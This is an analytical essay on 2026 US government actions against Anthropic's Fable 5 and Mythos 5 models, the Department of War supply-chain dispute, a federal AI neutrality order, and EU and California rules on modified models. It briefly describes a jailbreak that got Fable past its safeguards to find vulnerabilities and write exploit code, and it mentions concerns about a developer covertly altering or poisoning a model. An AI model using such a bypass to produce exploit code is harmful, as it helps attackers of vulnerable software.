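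On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence for both. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the notice as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it must get a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

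The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and it later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers' prompts had led Fable to point out a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account, which is that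 Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

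The tests are a good answer to what the Amazon researchers did with Fable. They don't show how well the same trick would have worked on harder flaws, where Fable's weights are much stronger than Haiku's. An official might reasonably have worried about that, but the government did not make that case in public. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

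Access returned in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, the less restricted version. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Poireault describes the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked until the department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and it returned the next day.

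The model came back with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". That assessment of the old safeguards somewhat weakens the case for the order, which was a response to them.

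Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that clearly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools if Anthropic's tests are right.

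It is not clear that any of this was a legal condition of the return. The letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details, and Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

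### Whether the order treated them as one model

The order's wording suggests two separate models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, quotes the requirement as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". But the June letters are probably a poor guide to whether officials considered them the same model, because anyone who wants to control two products will list both names, if only to avoid leaving a gap.

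Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, so a jailbreak of Fable is not in itself a reason to take Mythos away from them. It would be a reason if officials were worried about the weights that both products share, in which case the regulator was taking the one-model view. But officials may also have stopped everything first and sorted out the details afterwards. The letter gave no reasons, so the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

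By 26 June the department was treating the two products differently. It let the more dangerous configuration go to people it trusted and held back the safer one, which was meant for people it could not check. Both had the same weights, so the weights alone cannot explain the difference in treatment. It makes sense if what matters is who uses a model and what they can get from it.

Export law also distinguishes between handing over a technology and letting someone use it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what leaves the country when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Handing over the weights would probably count as a release of technology, and under US rules a release to a foreign national is an export even if it happens inside the United States. But Fable's users never see the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has treated cloud computing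 as a service outside the rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself reveal it. The essay also compares Fable with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States human-readable source code can be an export, but giving the same person the compiled program is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The Commerce Department could reply that giving users access to a model slowly releases it, because they can copy the model from its answers, a process called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this reply is weak, since sharing a compiled program does not count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

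The department's authority is fairly strong if the controlled item is the weights, but a permit to send Mythos abroad would then be a permit to send the file that also runs Fable. Treating access as the controlled item lets the department distinguish the two products, as it did on 26 June, but this relies on the reading of the law that is hardest to defend. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

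Greenberg Traurig warned companies that used the models not to assume that the order affected only software that requested "Mythos" by name. It advised them to check aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that could still reach either version.

### The terms Anthropic kept for the Department of War

The Department of War already had its own version of Claude, in the Claude Gov line, when it fell out with Anthropic over the contract. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of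 Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the company's limits on weapons and surveillance. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. It also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to deal with, so requiring only that surveillance be lawful was too weak a limit.

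On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later held it against the government that these threats implied the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

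Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
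| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had stretched a law about covert sabotage to cover an open disagreement over terms. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the orders. The department may still choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

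Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, it cannot alter the model or shut it down. It also can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so any change means training a new model, which the department tests before use. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. By the summer it had dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would do so.

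The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same training process. In its opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the test under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how customers use its product.

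The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Only one of the two designations therefore remains in force. Neither ruling looks final. The government had appealed against Judge Lin's earlier injunction of March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the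 court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the impetus for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to "contractually authorize" the two uses, and Judge Lin later found that the limits were purely contractual. If Anthropic had trained all the refusals out of Claude Gov, the contract would still have forbidden the two uses and the department would still have objected. Anthropic could have met the demand by deleting two clauses, without changing the model's weights. For the department, Claude with the clauses and Claude without them were therefore different products, although no test of the model could have told them apart.

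Retraining is slightly relevant, because Anthropic's reason for the weapons clause was that Claude was unreliable. The company might have dropped that clause for a more reliable model, but its reason for the surveillance clause would still have applied however much the model improved.

The department also said in a court filing that it worried Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as an admission that signing the new terms would not have protected the company. Sceptics made the same complaint about the hidden safeguard on Fable, but the department is a customer with far more power than a machine learning researcher. Even if a developer removes a contract term to satisfy a customer, the new contract can't prove what the developer did in training.

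Both designations applied to Anthropic as a supplier and did not distinguish Claude Gov from the commercial models. The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in general. In April, White House officials were nonetheless discussing cooperation with the company on one model, Mythos, and the court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

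### The order on "woke AI"

Before the dispute over military terms, which concerned limits on what the government could do with a model, President Trump had signed an order about what models say. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in time.

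The order applies only to what the government buys, and it expresses some reluctance to regulate the private market. Critics expected it to affect the private market anyway. They reasoned that no large developer would want to lose federal business and that training a separate model for the government would cost too much, so developers would train one model to satisfy the government and sell it to everyone.

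Let *C* be the yearly cost of a separate government version and *H* what the developer would lose by giving its other customers the government's version. The argument works only if

*C* > *H*.

Cost is a weak reason for a company to change every version of its model. *C* would be enormous if the company had to train a new model from scratch, but changing how a model talks about politics doesn't require that. Perplexity made a very similar change to DeepSeek-R1 at little cost, and the earlier rough estimate for testing and running a variant was about $1 million a year, before vetting and salaries. By comparison, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million in the same month as the order.

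In December 2025, the White House budget office followed the order with a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles", which made a separate model even less necessary. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a vendor's usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as information about training, system prompts and tests for bias. Under the order, the budget office had to let vendors meet the transparency requirement through disclosures such as the system prompt, and avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A developer whose ordinary model is reasonably neutral could therefore comply by supplying these documents, and one whose model needed correcting could try a different system prompt before building a variant.

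Developers' actions only partly fit the critics' prediction. In August 2025, a month after the order, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches for a nominal $1. Evidently the cost of a separate line did not deter Anthropic, even where it could expect almost no revenue. But Anthropic had already built Claude Gov for national security work, where the order allows exceptions. The deal therefore shows that a developer can afford a government version, but not that any developer made one to satisfy the order.

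Developers did, however, work on political neutrality in the models everyone uses. OpenAI published a test of political bias in ChatGPT in October 2025 and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. Anthropic published a test of Claude's even-handedness in November. Both could fairly be cited as signs of the order's influence, but Anthropic wrote that it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order. A company with hundreds of millions of users also has commercial reasons not to alienate people on either side of politics.

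That suggests a better form of the critics' argument, in which *H* is close to zero. If most customers prefer a more neutral model or don't mind one, the developer will change every version because it loses nothing by doing so. The critics' prediction would then come true, but the cost of a second version would have little to do with it. The prediction would fail for a change that ordinary customers hated, because the developer would then have good reason to pay for two versions.

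### When a changed model counts as a new one

Safety regulators need a rule for how to treat a changed model. Without one, a developer could avoid a duty by renaming a model, or would have to repeat a full assessment after every small update. The European Union and California have written different rules for this.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. These duties are heavier if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In its July 2025 guidelines on applying these rules, the European Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life. It considers the model to be the same one, rather than a new one, whatever the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

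Under this rule, Fable and Mythos are one model, as Anthropic says. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber are also one model, because OpenAI did the retraining itself and the amount of retraining makes no difference. If SemiAnalysis is right about how long OpenAI reused GPT-4o's base model, a literal reading would make about 18 months of flagship products a single model. Hardly anyone who used them would describe them that way, but the reading is useful because it stops a provider from escaping its duties by splitting one expensive training run into many cheap products.

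A different company that modifies the model faces a different test. It becomes a provider in its own right if the change is significant enough, and as an indication of that the Commission uses computation:

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model.

If the company can't find out or estimate the second figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

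Perplexity would not become the provider of a new model by retraining R1. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours to train, and a third of that is 930,000. The threshold for R1 must be higher, because R1 had further training. Perplexity's retraining probably took no more than about 1,400 GPU-hours, or less than 0.2 per cent of the threshold. This comparison is approximate because the guidelines count operations, not GPU-hours. Cursor would exceed the threshold, on the reading that its own training used three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's, which is nine times the threshold.

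A third of the computation used to train the original model is a sensible threshold for measuring effort, and it spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune open models. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects. OpenAI has not published how much computation its cyber training took, but making a model so much more compliant does not require a third of the original computation. An outside company could do the same to an open model and stay far below the threshold. The Commission presents the threshold as indicative, which leaves it some room to consider the effects as well.

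The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, partly fills this gap for the original developers. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must write a safety report on each one and update it when something materially undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Further post-training, new tools or a material change in how people use the model can all do that. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before release. Under the Code, GPT-5.4-Cyber needs no report as a new model but might well need an updated one. Mythos might too. Selling the same weights with the classifiers off doesn't change the model's knowledge, but it removes a safeguard that Fable's safety case relies on.

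California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

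| Rule | Same weights, fewer safeguards (Fable to Mythos) | Retrained by the same developer (GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-Cyber) | Retrained by another company (R1 to R1 1776) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same model | Same model, however much training it took | New provider only above about a third of the original computation |
| EU Code of Practice | Same model, but the safety report may need updating | Same model, but the safety report may need updating | Applies only if the company becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model and signs |
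| SB 53 | Probably not a modified version, but the report has to give the right restrictions | New report if the modification is "substantial" | Unclear for a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model |

The last column uses R1 1776 as an example of the type of change. R1 itself is far too small for SB 53.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", which could refer to the amount of training or to the change in what the model does. A short run of cyber training uses little computation but greatly changes what the model will do for a customer, so it would be a substantial modification only under the second reading. That reading fits the law better, because the report is supposed to inform the public about risk, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes serious cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A careful developer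 would publish a report in either case, since writing one takes little extra work after it has done the tests.

The question is harder for a configuration, because switching off Fable's classifiers modifies the service, while the law refers to a version of the model. Anthropic avoided the problem in June by describing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single system card and releasing them on the same day. If it had sold Fable alone and offered Mythos six months later, it could have argued that it had released nothing new. But the general restrictions on use in its report would have been wrong for the Mythos customers.

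SB 53's duty to publish mostly doesn't apply to helpful-only versions, because the law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, and it exempts access given mainly for developing or testing the model. The largest developers must still send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which can cover versions that have no product name or customers.
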